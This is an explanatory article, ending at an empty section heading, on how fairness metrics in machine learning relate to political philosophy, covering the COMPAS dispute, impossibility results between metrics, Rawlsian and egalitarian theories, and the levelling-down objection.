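# Fair Machine Learning and Political Philosophy

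## Fairness metrics and theories of justice: what the debate is about

Fair machine learning is a field of research, mostly within computer science, that defines, measures and enforces fairness in systems that learn from data. Banks use such systems to predict who will repay a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and some courts use them to predict which defendants will commit another crime. These systems find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. They can be accurate on average and still make far more errors for one racial group or sex than for another. Researchers try to express fairness as a mathematical condition, called a fairness metric, that usually compares groups. They then build algorithms that meet the condition.

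Political philosophers have worked on fairness for much longer than computer scientists have. They ask how a society should distribute rights, opportunities and income, and what its members owe one another, and they defend their answers by argument. Computer scientists working on fair machine learning have cited them since the field's early days. People in and around the field disagree about whether this makes fair machine learning a branch of political philosophy or a technical discipline that has borrowed some of the vocabulary.

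### From discrimination to fairness

Research on fair machine learning began under the name "discrimination-aware data mining". In the paper *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied rules that software extracts from databases and that a lender or a benefits office then applies to people. Following civil rights law, they defined discrimination as unequal treatment of people because they belong to some category or minority, without regard to individual merit. They showed that deleting race or sex from the data does not prevent discrimination when other information reveals it. Their model case was redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, in which an applicant's address may serve as a stand-in for race.

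Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wrote about fairness instead and called their approach normative. Their survey of related work listed two books by the American philosopher John Rawls, *A Theory of Justice* and *Justice as Fairness*, and the economist John Roemer's work on equality of opportunity. But they described their work as "local", meaning that it dealt with one decision-maker's problem, and granted that local solutions do not in general add up to a solution for a whole society. By August 2016, *Algorithmic Bias*, a conference tutorial by Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo (2016), had the subtitle "from discrimination discovery to fairness-aware data mining". The change of word mattered because, as Binns (2017) pointed out in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, philosophers treat discrimination and fairness as separate topics.

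The field grew quickly after that. The first conference on fairness, accountability and transparency sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, took place in 2018, according to *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024). In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) collected 1,570 papers from computer science and law. Most were about fairness in general, but the share about a particular domain, such as health or hiring, rose from 12 per cent in 2016 to 28 per cent in 2023. They also found that papers on criminal risk assessment increased markedly after 2016, and they linked the increase to one piece of journalism.

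### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. It bases the score on answers to a questionnaire and does not use race as an input. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The tool became famous on May 23, 2016, when ProPublica, an American news organisation, accused it of bias against black defendants in the article *Machine Bias*.

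ProPublica's companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the figures. The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender, although an arrest is not a proven crime, and treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 805 (45 per cent) as higher risk. Of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 349 (23 per cent) as higher risk. The opposite mistake favoured white defendants, as 48 per cent of white reoffenders had received a low score, compared with 28 per cent of black reoffenders.

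Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that the tool predicts equally well for both races. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this. Among defendants with a higher-risk rating, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. The company called the gap in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also disputed the article in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. According to a later summary by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, they found that a given score goes with the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

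ProPublica stood by the story. Its reply quoted Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, who said that "from the perspective of the sentencer it might be unbiased," but that a defendant could see it as biased. Northpointe had also complained that the reporters grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* countered that the gap widens to three to one if only high scores are counted.

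Both sides could be right about the numbers because they used different denominators. ProPublica measured the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had flagged, while Northpointe measured the share of flagged people who reoffended. In its plain-language reply, ProPublica confused the two by describing the 45 per cent as a share of higher-risk black defendants, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes the same mistake in defining the false positive rate. Changing the denominator reverses the direction of the gap between black and white defendants. Among those rated higher-risk, 37 per cent of black defendants did not reoffend, compared with 41 per cent of white defendants.

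Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing mistake had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake also distorted the predictive figures on which Northpointe's side of the argument rests. It barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's main finding.

### The main metrics on one example

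Suppose a tool assesses two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. In A, 500 people later reoffend, and in B, 200 do. These shares, 50 and 20 per cent, are the groups' base rates. The tool flags 500 people in A, 400 of them correctly, and 200 people in B, 160 of them correctly. It therefore misses 100 reoffenders in A and 40 in B.

| Quantity | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the tool flags (statistical parity) | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 200/1,000 = 0.20 | No |
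| Share of flagged people who reoffend (predictive parity) | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 | Yes |
| Share of reoffenders whom the tool flags (true positive rate) | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 | Yes |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags (false positive rate) | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 | No |

Statistical parity holds when each group receives a given decision at the same rate. It is the simplest metric and ignores who reoffends. To reach it here, the tool would have to flag 500 people in B, at least 300 of them wrongly, or cut its flags in A to 200 and miss at least 300 reoffenders. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) thinks the metric is well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro 2016)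 raises two general objections, following Dwork and colleagues. The first is that a bank could satisfy the metric by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the percentages match. The second is that the metric rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups.

Predictive parity, Northpointe's metric, holds when the share of flagged people who have the predicted trait is equal across groups. In the example, that share is 0.8 in both groups. Calibration within groups is a related metric that applies to risk scores. It requires that, in every group, the share of people with a given score who have the trait equals that score, so that three in ten people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, whichever group they are in. For a yes-or-no tool like this one, calibration is stricter than predictive parity because it also covers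 unflagged people. The tool in the example fails it, because an unflagged person has a 20 per cent chance of reoffending in A (100 out of 500) and a 5 per cent chance in B (40 out of 800).

ProPublica's complaint corresponds to equalized odds, a metric Hardt and colleagues introduced, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the tool misses, or one minus the true positive rate. Under equalized odds, once a person's actual outcome is known, their group gives no further information about the prediction. A perfect predictor always meets this requirement. The tool in the example has a false negative rate of 0.20 in both groups, but it fails on false positives because it is four times as likely to flag someone in A who will never reoffend as such a person in B.

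Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the good outcome. In lending, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one in either group. In the reoffending example, the good outcome is that a person does not reoffend, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates, and the tool fails it. Their formula treats the good outcome as the positive one. A reader who misses this will compare the true positive rates for reoffending instead and wrongly conclude that the tool passes.

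Individual fairness, proposed by Dwork and colleagues, requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment, without comparing groups. It assumes a function d(x, y) that measures how different two people x and y are for the purposes of the task. The classifier may use chance, so it gives each person a set of probabilities over outcomes, and the distance between the probabilities for x and those for y must never exceed d(x, y). For example, two applicants who are nearly alike in creditworthiness must have nearly equal chances of a loan. Giving everyone the same probabilities would satisfy the condition, so the designer looks for the most useful classifier that satisfies it. The difficulty is in specifying d, and Dwork and colleagues admitted that justifying access to such a measure is among the hardest parts of their framework. They suggested that a regulator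 or a civil rights organisation might supply it and, citing Rawls, that it should be public and open to revision.

A designer can enforce these conditions at several points. Hardt and colleagues leave the trained system unchanged and adjust its outputs, using different cut-offs for different groups and, where necessary, some randomness. Auditors mostly compute a metric and compare it with a fixed limit. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, still introduces the field through statistical parity and equalized odds, but objects to comparing metrics with a fixed limit. An auditor who looks at small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, will often find apparent violations that are only statistical noise. This problem does not arise in the example, because its numbers are stipulated.

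### Why the metrics conflict

The unequal false positive rates in the example do not come from careless design. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN reoffenders, and the tool flags some share of them, the true positive rate (TPR), which makes TPR × pN correct flags. Write PPV, for positive predictive value, for the share of all flags that are correct. For each correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Divide the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend, and N drops out:

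FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in group B. PPV and TPR are equal in the two groups, so the only factor that can differ is the first, the odds of reoffending, which are four times as high in A.

Chouldechova's result follows from her equation. If a tool satisfies predictive parity at some threshold and the base rates differ between groups, it cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at that threshold. There are exceptions, though not among real tools. One is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, so its false positive rate is zero in every group. Another is a tool that catches no reoffenders.

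The tool cannot have the same true positive rate, false positive rate and PPV in both groups, but the designer can choose which of the three will differ. To bring A's false positive rate down to 0.05 while keeping PPV at 0.8, the tool could flag only 100 of A's 500 reoffenders, compared with 160 of B's 200. Alternatively, the designer could keep the true positive rates and raise B's false positive rate to 0.20. This would not help anyone in A, and the tool would flag 120 more people in B who will never reoffend, so only half of those flagged in B would be reoffenders.

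Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a method of assigning scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people without the trait being predicted have the same average score in both groups, and that people with the trait do too.

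Suppose that people without the trait have an average score of x in both groups, and people with it have an average score of y in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If the base rates differ, so do the odds p/(1 − p), and the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

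Requiring the three conditions to hold only approximately does not help much either. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that this is possible only when the data come close to allowing perfect prediction or to having equal base rates, and that the permitted deviation from these cases shrinks to zero as the approximation tightens. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including a human judge's.

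The difference in base rates explains part of the COMPAS gap. In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending were about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Their false positive rate was 1.9 times as high. The other two factors in the equation account for the remainder. The tool caught a larger share of black reoffenders (72 per cent against 52), which widened the gap, and its flags were slightly more often right for black defendants, which narrowed it. Given predictive parity, some gap was therefore unavoidable, but not one of exactly this size. The base rates are also rates of arrest, and they come from a dataset that Barenstein showed to be faulty.

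Hardly any of this was new in 2016. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) reviews the American research on educational and employment tests that followed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that two of the leading criteria are incompatible unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group membership, the same two exceptions as in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates as a criterion, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it. Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and needed explicit treatment. Work on definitions largely stopped after a special journal issue that year. In 2001 Cole wrote that three decades of research had supplied no analysis that could unequivocally show a test to be fair or unfair.

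Kleinberg and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their new theorem and declined to recommend any way of resolving the conflict. Chouldechova, who proved another, called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Hardt and colleagues proved a different kind of limit. All the group metrics above are what they call "oblivious", which means that they depend only on the joint statistics of group, prediction and outcome. Situations that have different causes, and that most people would judge differently, can produce exactly the same statistics. Group A's base rate of 50 per cent might reflect more crime, heavier policing of the same amount of crime, or the effects of poverty that an earlier government brought about, and every number in the table would be the same. Theories of justice address questions such as which of these explanations is true and whether it matters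 for how A's members should be treated.

### Theories of justice

Rawls is the most discussed philosopher in the debate about fair machine learning. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is about what he called the basic structure of society, which *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) glosses as the political constitution and the principal economic and social arrangements. Rawls began with these institutions because they shape people's prospects from birth. To find principles for them, he proposed a thought experiment called the original position, in which people must agree on the rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about how societies work, but not their own class, race, sex, talents or idea of a good life, so they cannot choose rules to favour themselves.

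Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second governs social and economic inequalities and has two parts. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with equal talent and willingness have equal prospects whatever their social origin. Banning discrimination is not enough to achieve this, since a medical school that admits strictly by examination results still falls short if only wealthy families can afford the schooling that leads to good results. The difference principle requires that the remaining inequalities most benefit the least advantaged. Higher pay for surgeons is just if it improves the prospects of the worst-off group more than any other arrangement would. The first principle takes priority over the second, so liberty may not be traded for wealth,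 and fair opportunity takes priority over the difference principle.

Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when they come from unchosen circumstances rather than choices. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) places this view among theories that start from equal shares and permit departures for which people are themselves responsible, with the added demand that society limit the effects of brute luck. A person whose income is low because of a congenital illness has a claim on others, while someone who gambled the same income away has a weaker claim or none. What the view implies in practice depends heavily on how the cases in between are classified. A criminal record reflects choices, but also the neighbourhood in which someone grew up and how often the police patrolled it, and a risk score does not show how much each contributed.

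Relational egalitarians think that both of these approaches attend too much to who gets what. For them, equality means that people stand as equals, and domination, stigma and servility undermine it more than unequal holdings do. Elizabeth Anderson, the best-known defender of the view, objected that luck egalitarianism would have officials pry into whose misfortunes are their own fault and would offer pity to the untalented. If two benefits offices paid out identical sums, but one made applicants from a particular minority prove each month that they were not cheating, a relational egalitarian would find an injustice in that office despite the equal distribution. Computer scientists mostly measure how a system distributes decisions or errors, so it is not obvious what they could compute to capture this kind of injustice.

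Theories of justice also differ in method. Ideal theory describes a just society, while nonideal theory is about what to do in an unjust one. The difference principle belongs to ideal theory, since Rawls worked it out for a society whose members accept and comply with the principles of justice. Tang and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a music school that admits violinists. One can describe a world in which admission would be fair and measure the school against it, or start with the injustices that affect applicants now and try to make next year's admissions less biased. As an example of the second method, they cite Anderson's proposal to find the mechanisms that produce an injustice and then determine who is responsible for changing them. The two methods can lead to different advice. For example, groups in a just society might not differ much in arrests or exam results, and a rule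 suited to that society, such as ignoring race, may do harm in a society where groups do differ much.

### Two questions

Researchers in fair machine learning have to choose among conflicting metrics, and they can't settle the choice mathematically. This raises the question of what kind of field fair machine learning is. If choosing a metric amounts to taking a position on justice, researchers do political philosophy whenever they choose one, whether or not they know it. The field looks more like statistics or engineering if legislators, courts or clients choose the metric and researchers work out the consequences.

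The other question is how the field should use the work of the philosophers it cites. Binns described the early references to political philosophy as "limited and somewhat ad-hoc", which fits Dwork and colleagues' inclusion of two books by Rawls in their list of related work. Such a reference may only need to acknowledge the books. But a paper that uses Rawls's name to support a metric seems to need an accurate account of what he held and an argument from there to the metric.

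## The view that fair machine learning needs political philosophy

Someone who calls fair machine learning a branch of political philosophy may mean only that researchers in both fields ask the same questions, such as when it is unjust to treat people unequally. A stronger claim is that fair machine learning researchers should use philosophers' methods, which include drawing distinctions, stating principles and testing them against cases. The strongest claim is that an answer to a question like "which error rates should be equal?" is only as well justified as the philosophical argument for it, however sound the mathematics.

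A person can accept one of these claims without the others. For example, legislators and philosophers both ask when the state may hold someone awaiting trial, but legislators settle the matter by voting. Writers who want more philosophy in fair machine learning don't always distinguish the claims, and they have a much better case that the two fields share questions than that fair machine learning depends on philosophical argument.

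### The same questions

Deborah Hellman, the law professor who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness, argues that "fairness" has its ordinary meaning in this debate. People who argue about whether a risk score is fair disagree about what fairness requires. Hardly anyone rejects the principle of treating like cases alike, and both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to it. ProPublica compared defendants who did not reoffend, while Northpointe compared defendants who had the same scores. Deciding which similarity matters requires a view of what fairness demands, and Hellman complains that researchers rarely state theirs. She writes that the literature "has a hole at its very center" and that its authors often talk past one another.

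The complaint applies to philosophers too. Several philosophers in Hellman's survey defend incompatible metrics, and one relies on an intuition that Hellman doubts is widely shared. So although fair machine learning lacks an argument at a crucial point, philosophers may not have a finished one to supply.

In *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, Michelson (2023) describes the field as related to bioethics and business ethics but with a surprisingly narrow range of moral concerns. Most of its researchers study disparities between groups in one-off classification tasks. One problem they miss, according to Michelson, is algorithmic collusion, in which sellers' pricing software learns to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. Every customer pays more, so a metric that compares groups may not detect the harm.

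Michelson suggests measuring this unfairness with the average profit gain, which economists already use in simulated markets. It is the firms' average profit above the competitive level, divided by the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. If a firm would earn 10 under competition and 30 under monopoly, and the simulated firms earn 25 on average, the gain is 15/20, or 0.75.

Michelson wants researchers to tie every metric to a particular harm in a particular area of life, but concludes that philosophers have no justified way to weigh the trade-offs between conflicting metrics. Michelson agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that basic values such as liberty and equality do not reduce to a single value and that no "slide rule" exists for comparing them. On this view, a philosopher can explain to a court what it gives up by choosing predictive parity over equal false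 positive rates, but cannot show that the choice is right or wrong.

### Why accounts of discrimination fit algorithms badly

Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, set out in detail what fair machine learning could learn from philosophers. He began by asking what makes discrimination wrong.

Richard Arneson, Thomas Scanlon, Annabelle Lever and others argue that discrimination is wrong because the decision-maker feels animosity towards one group or systematically prefers another. The standard example is an employer who prefers a man to an equally qualified woman. Software has no such attitudes. Defenders of these accounts can still blame developers who deliberately build in a bias or carelessly overlook one, and they can condemn a model that has learned from prejudiced human judgments. In other cases, they would have to accept that the software does not discriminate, whatever else may be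 wrong with it. The error rates ProPublica reported would be the same whatever Northpointe's staff felt about black defendants, so on these accounts the rates alone do not show discrimination.

According to another popular account, discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. Border guards who search travellers from Muslim-majority countries more thoroughly are judging each traveller by a generalisation about a group, even if the generalisation is true. Predictive software is designed to apply such generalisations. A deterministic model gives the same output for any two people with the same recorded attributes, so if the account is right, every such model discriminates.

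Binns reported two objections to this account. One is that it covers too much. An employer who rejects smokers because they are less productive on average is also generalising, and few people would class that with racial discrimination. The other comes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued that decision-makers cannot avoid generalising. An employer who stops asking about smoking and gives applicants a productivity test instead is still generalising, now from test scores to behaviour at work. Unless the test is perfect, some people who do badly on it would have been good employees. If Schauer is right, the complaint is about imprecision, meaning how many people the employer misjudges, who they are, and what it would cost to judge them better.

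On one of these accounts, almost every algorithm is fair, and on the other, none is, so neither helps a designer tell a fair tool from an unfair one.

### What debates about equality imply for metrics and features

Binns therefore turned from discrimination to egalitarianism, the idea that people are in some basic sense equal and that certain inequalities should be corrected. He proposed that "fairness", as computer scientists use the word, is a placeholder for various egalitarian norms. Two researchers may each prove that a method is fair when one means that equally qualified people have equal chances and the other means that a burden is spread evenly. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, also calls the word a placeholder, but for ethical concerns more broadly. Michelson's pricing case supports Thomsen's wider reading, since software that overcharges everyone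 can be unfair without treating anyone unequally.

If "fairness" is a placeholder, a designer has to say which norm it stands for, and Binns reviewed several debates that bear on that choice. One is about what egalitarians should equalize, which philosophers call the "currency" of equality. Candidates include welfare, resources, and capabilities (a person's real ability to do certain things). Fairness metrics mostly bypass this question because they count decisions, on the assumption that everyone values a given decision equally. But of two defendants wrongly flagged and jailed for a week, one may lose a few days' pay and the other a job and a home. If defendants who would lose more are more common in one group, that group will suffer more of the harm even when false positive rates are equal.

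Philosophers also debate whether the same rule of equality applies everywhere. Michael Walzer argued that different "spheres" of social life have their own principles. Most people accept a test for a job but not for the right to vote, although both tests might offer everyone the same opportunity to pass. Binns inferred that a fairness metric can suit one use and not another. Equality of opportunity may be right for selecting job candidates. At airport security, a cruder rule of equal impact may be better even if base rates differ, because searching one group more than others can damage social solidarity.

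Luck egalitarianism bears more on a model's inputs than on the choice of fairness metric. COMPAS used facts about a defendant's family, friends and neighbourhood. Critics usually object that such facts correlate with race. A luck egalitarian would also object that defendants mostly do not choose these things, an objection that would apply even in a country with only one race. It can also be unfair to penalise people for what they did choose. Someone may stay in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it, and Binns suggested that such a choice may deserve protection, much as Elizabeth Anderson had argued that people who give up paid work to care for dependants should not lose out by it. A designer who sorts features into chosen and unchosen will therefore still get some cases wrong, and the data seldom include the facts needed to correct them, such as a person's reasons for living somewhere.

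The last of these debates concerns how an inequality arose. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a view "deontic" if it objects to how people produced an inequality, not to the inequality itself. Binns applied the idea to base rates. He quoted Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher of discrimination, on racial profiling: "Statistical facts are often facts about how we choose to act." If police records make profiling look accurate, this may be partly because of what the majority has done or failed to do. In the example of groups A and B, a deontic egalitarian would want to know why the base rates differ before discussing which metric to equalize.

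Binns wrote that only sociology, history and economics can show how particular groups came to be disadvantaged, so they have to take over "where analytic philosophy ends". He granted that knowing this history might not directly settle which fairness metric should apply. He added that some wrongs are not about how decisions are distributed, such as when a search engine presents a whole culture in a demeaning way.

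Binns made the whole claim about shared questions but only part of the claim about method. He argued that philosophers' distinctions would help researchers see their own assumptions, but not that they could choose a metric using philosophy alone. His admission about the other disciplines counts against that idea.

### From clarifying disputes to settling them

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) went further and examined a trade-off that many technical papers propose ways to manage. For example, an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview, finds that it favours men, and adjusts it. A man who was not interviewed then points to women with very similar qualifications who were. The adjustment seems to have improved fairness between groups but reduced fairness between individuals.

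Binns argued that the conflict arises because the employer has not said why men and women differ in the data, not because the principles themselves conflict. If the women's records understate their ability because of past unfairness, then a man and a woman with matching records are not really alike, and a good measure of similarity would account for that. If the records are an accurate guide to merit and the difference has no unjust cause, the employer has little reason to equalize the groups. In either case, only one complaint is justified. Philosophical analysis removes a problem here, but the employer still has to find out where the difference came from and decide whether this year's applicants should bear the burden of correcting it. The mathematical conflict can also return once someone chooses a particular measure of similarity.

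The philosophical article *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* also supports the claim about method. It argues that much of the debate about algorithms fails to connect with better-explored discussions of fairness, and it proposes bringing judgments about algorithms into line with judgments about ordinary discrimination in the job market. The author is "quite confident" of this but "less clear" about how to resolve the conflict between metrics.

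Leben (2020) argues in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* that, since a classifier cannot achieve parity on every metric, anyone who prefers one rate to another "must turn to normative principles for distributing goods" to justify the choice. Leben then tries to match particular principles to particular metrics, which is harder than showing that the choice needs some principle.

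A statute or a contract could settle which metric a designer must use without any philosophy. Leben's side can rightly reply that people can still ask whether the legislature chose a fair metric, and they will need reasons to answer. It is still an open question whether the reasons philosophers have offered are strong enough to decide between metrics.

### Levelling down

The clearest evidence that ignoring this literature has drawbacks concerns a problem philosophers had discussed for years before most fairness metrics existed. Suppose a designer wants equalized odds in the example of groups A and B and uses Hardt and colleagues' procedure to adjust the tool's outputs, here by lottery. The lottery would randomly cancel 8 of B's 200 flags and flag 128 of the 800 people in B whom the tool had cleared. On average, the result is as follows.

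| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The tool now satisfies equalized odds, but it wrongly flags 120 more people in B and helps no one in A. The only people who gain are the eight in B whose flags the lottery cancelled. Yet if both kinds of error are equally bad, this is the most accurate solution the procedure can reach from the tool's yes-or-no outputs.

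Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means achieving fairness by making every group worse off or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst off. They trace it to the way researchers usually state their problem, which is to reduce the gaps between groups while keeping as much of the original accuracy as possible. A gap can be closed by improving results for the worse-off group or by worsening them for the better-off group. Adjusting the outputs can always reduce accuracy for B, but it cannot supply missing information about people in A. That requires better data or a better model, which costs more.

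Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a tool that detects cancer less reliably in some patients than in others. A developer can close the gap by making the tool miss more cancers in the group it serves well. They also ran tests with Fairlearn and an IBM toolkit, two widely used software packages for enforcing fairness metrics, and found levelling down in the results.

Changing the metric does not remove the difficulty, because a developer can treat the better-off group worse to meet any condition that only compares groups. Thomsen raises versions of the same objection against equal rates of positive decisions, equal accuracy and equal proportions of false positives to false negatives. Thomsen concludes that a disparity is not bad in itself and that indirect discrimination is bad because of the harm it causes. The means can also be objectionable apart from the result. *Does the End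 Justify the Means?* (2022) examines the morality of Hardt and colleagues' procedure, considering separately its use of different cut-offs for different groups and its use of chance. In the example, a random draw flags 128 people in B, and it would be hard to justify that to any of them.

### Parfit's objection and the replies

In 1995, Parfit stated the levelling-down objection to what he called telic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. If this view is right, the disappearance of an inequality must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it comes about. Blinding everyone who can see would then make the world better in one way, since it would remove an inequality between them and the blind. Parfit thought many people would find this absurd. Anyone who takes this view of unequal false positive rates has to say that the 120 extra wrong flags in B achieved something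 of value.

Some telic egalitarians accept that levelling down can be better in one respect but deny that this is absurd, because equality is one value among several and levelling down can still be much worse overall. Larry Temkin, who has defended this reply, rejects the assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He argues that something is wrong if the wicked flourish while the good suffer, even if making the wicked worse off would benefit nobody. But this reply does not help a designer who makes equalized odds a fixed requirement, because doing so gives equality absolute priority over everyone's welfare, which even telic egalitarians generally do not do. This is why Mittelstadt and colleagues subtitled their paper "Levelling down and strict egalitarianism by default".

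Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection because they do not value equal outcomes as such. They may hold that A's higher error rate is unjust because it results from discriminatory policing. People in A would then have a claim to better treatment, which flagging more people in B would not meet. Others replace equality with priority, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian has no reason to level down, because doing so does not benefit the worse off.

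In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill argues that the most plausible forms of egalitarianism are neither straightforwardly telic nor deontic, and that we must first explain the different ways an inequality can be bad. An inequality may stigmatise people or let some dominate others. Removing it can do some good even if everyone's material position stays the same or gets worse. A defender of parity might say something similar about A and B. When only one group runs a high risk of wrongful detention, its members may reasonably feel that the courts place little value on them, and members of the other group have little incentive to demand a better tool.

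This is the best defence of levelling down, but it depends on facts. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that levelling down can itself cause stigma and loss of solidarity, and that it uses up opportunities to help the worse-off group. They consider several possible justifications and find that the field does not do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to show whether any of them holds in practice. A court that adopted the lottery in B would need evidence that people in A felt more respected as a result, and it is hard to believe they would.

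### Parity without levelling down

A designer can also close the gap by helping A. The simplest way is to cancel three-quarters of A's flags at random, which lowers A's false positive rate to B's. This is not levelling down, because 75 innocent people benefit. But the tool now misses 300 more reoffenders, and some of their victims will probably live among the people in A. The groups also have very different false negative rates.

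Better information avoids that drawback. If new data allowed the tool to clear 75 of the 100 people it wrongly flags in A without missing more reoffenders, it would satisfy equalized odds, and nobody would be worse off except whoever paid for the data. Flags would then be correct 94 per cent of the time in A and 80 per cent in B, so predictive parity would fail, as Chouldechova's theorem implies.

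Rules can also exclude levelling down directly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality between groups with a rule that each group must be at least as well off as it would be without any fairness requirement. In the example, this would rule out the lottery in B and leave only solutions that improve matters for A.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing strict parity with a minimum rate constraint, a limit on harm that every group must meet. With a maximum false positive rate of 0.10, B's rate could stay at 0.05 and A's would have to fall by half. The groups would still be unequal, but the only change would benefit the worse-off group. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a software toolkit that can enforce such constraints. In one demonstration, on images of skin conditions, the user requires the model to detect at least 70 per cent of positive cases in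 every group.

According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), the risk of levelling down returns if a designer requires the share of people above such a threshold to be equal across groups, since lowering the share in every group could satisfy that requirement. The designer can avoid this risk by comparing each group with the threshold instead of with the other groups.

Scarcity sets another limit. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down caused by the method of enforcing fairness from losses that a shortage makes unavoidable. If a clinic already fills all 100 of its follow-up appointments, it can offer more to one group only by offering fewer to another. This is true under any fairness constraint, although a better predictor might direct the appointments to patients who need them more.

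Someone also has to choose the threshold. A maximum false positive rate of 0.10 allows the tool to flag up to 50 innocent people in A, and a maximum of 0.05 allows up to 25. Sufficientarians have an old problem like this one. They hold that justice requires everyone to have enough, but they have never agreed on how much is enough.

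## The view that it is a technical field which takes its values from others

On the view that fair machine learning is a technical field, society, a court or a client supplies the norm. Computer scientists state it precisely, work out what must be given up to meet it, and prove which norms cannot be met together. A legislature, for example, could end the argument about thresholds by writing one into law. If a statute banned any tool that flags more than 10 per cent of the innocent people in a group, a computer scientist could build a tool that complies without having an opinion about whether 10 per cent is right. Structural engineers work this way when they design a bridge to a safety margin that the state has set.

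Dwork and colleagues designed their framework so that an outside body could fix the measure of similarity between people and a company could then pursue profit within it. They thought this "frees the vendor from regulatory concerns". Later researchers kept this arrangement. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) leaves the choice of measure to others, possibly including sociologists and legal scholars, and examines what a designer can guarantee after learning the measure for only a sample of pairs of people. It shows that a full guarantee is impossible, whatever the measure. An event at Brookings (2020) with the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth included a short account of the general method, which is to commit to a definition of fairness, write it into the code and then explore the consequences.

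### Results that hold on any theory of justice

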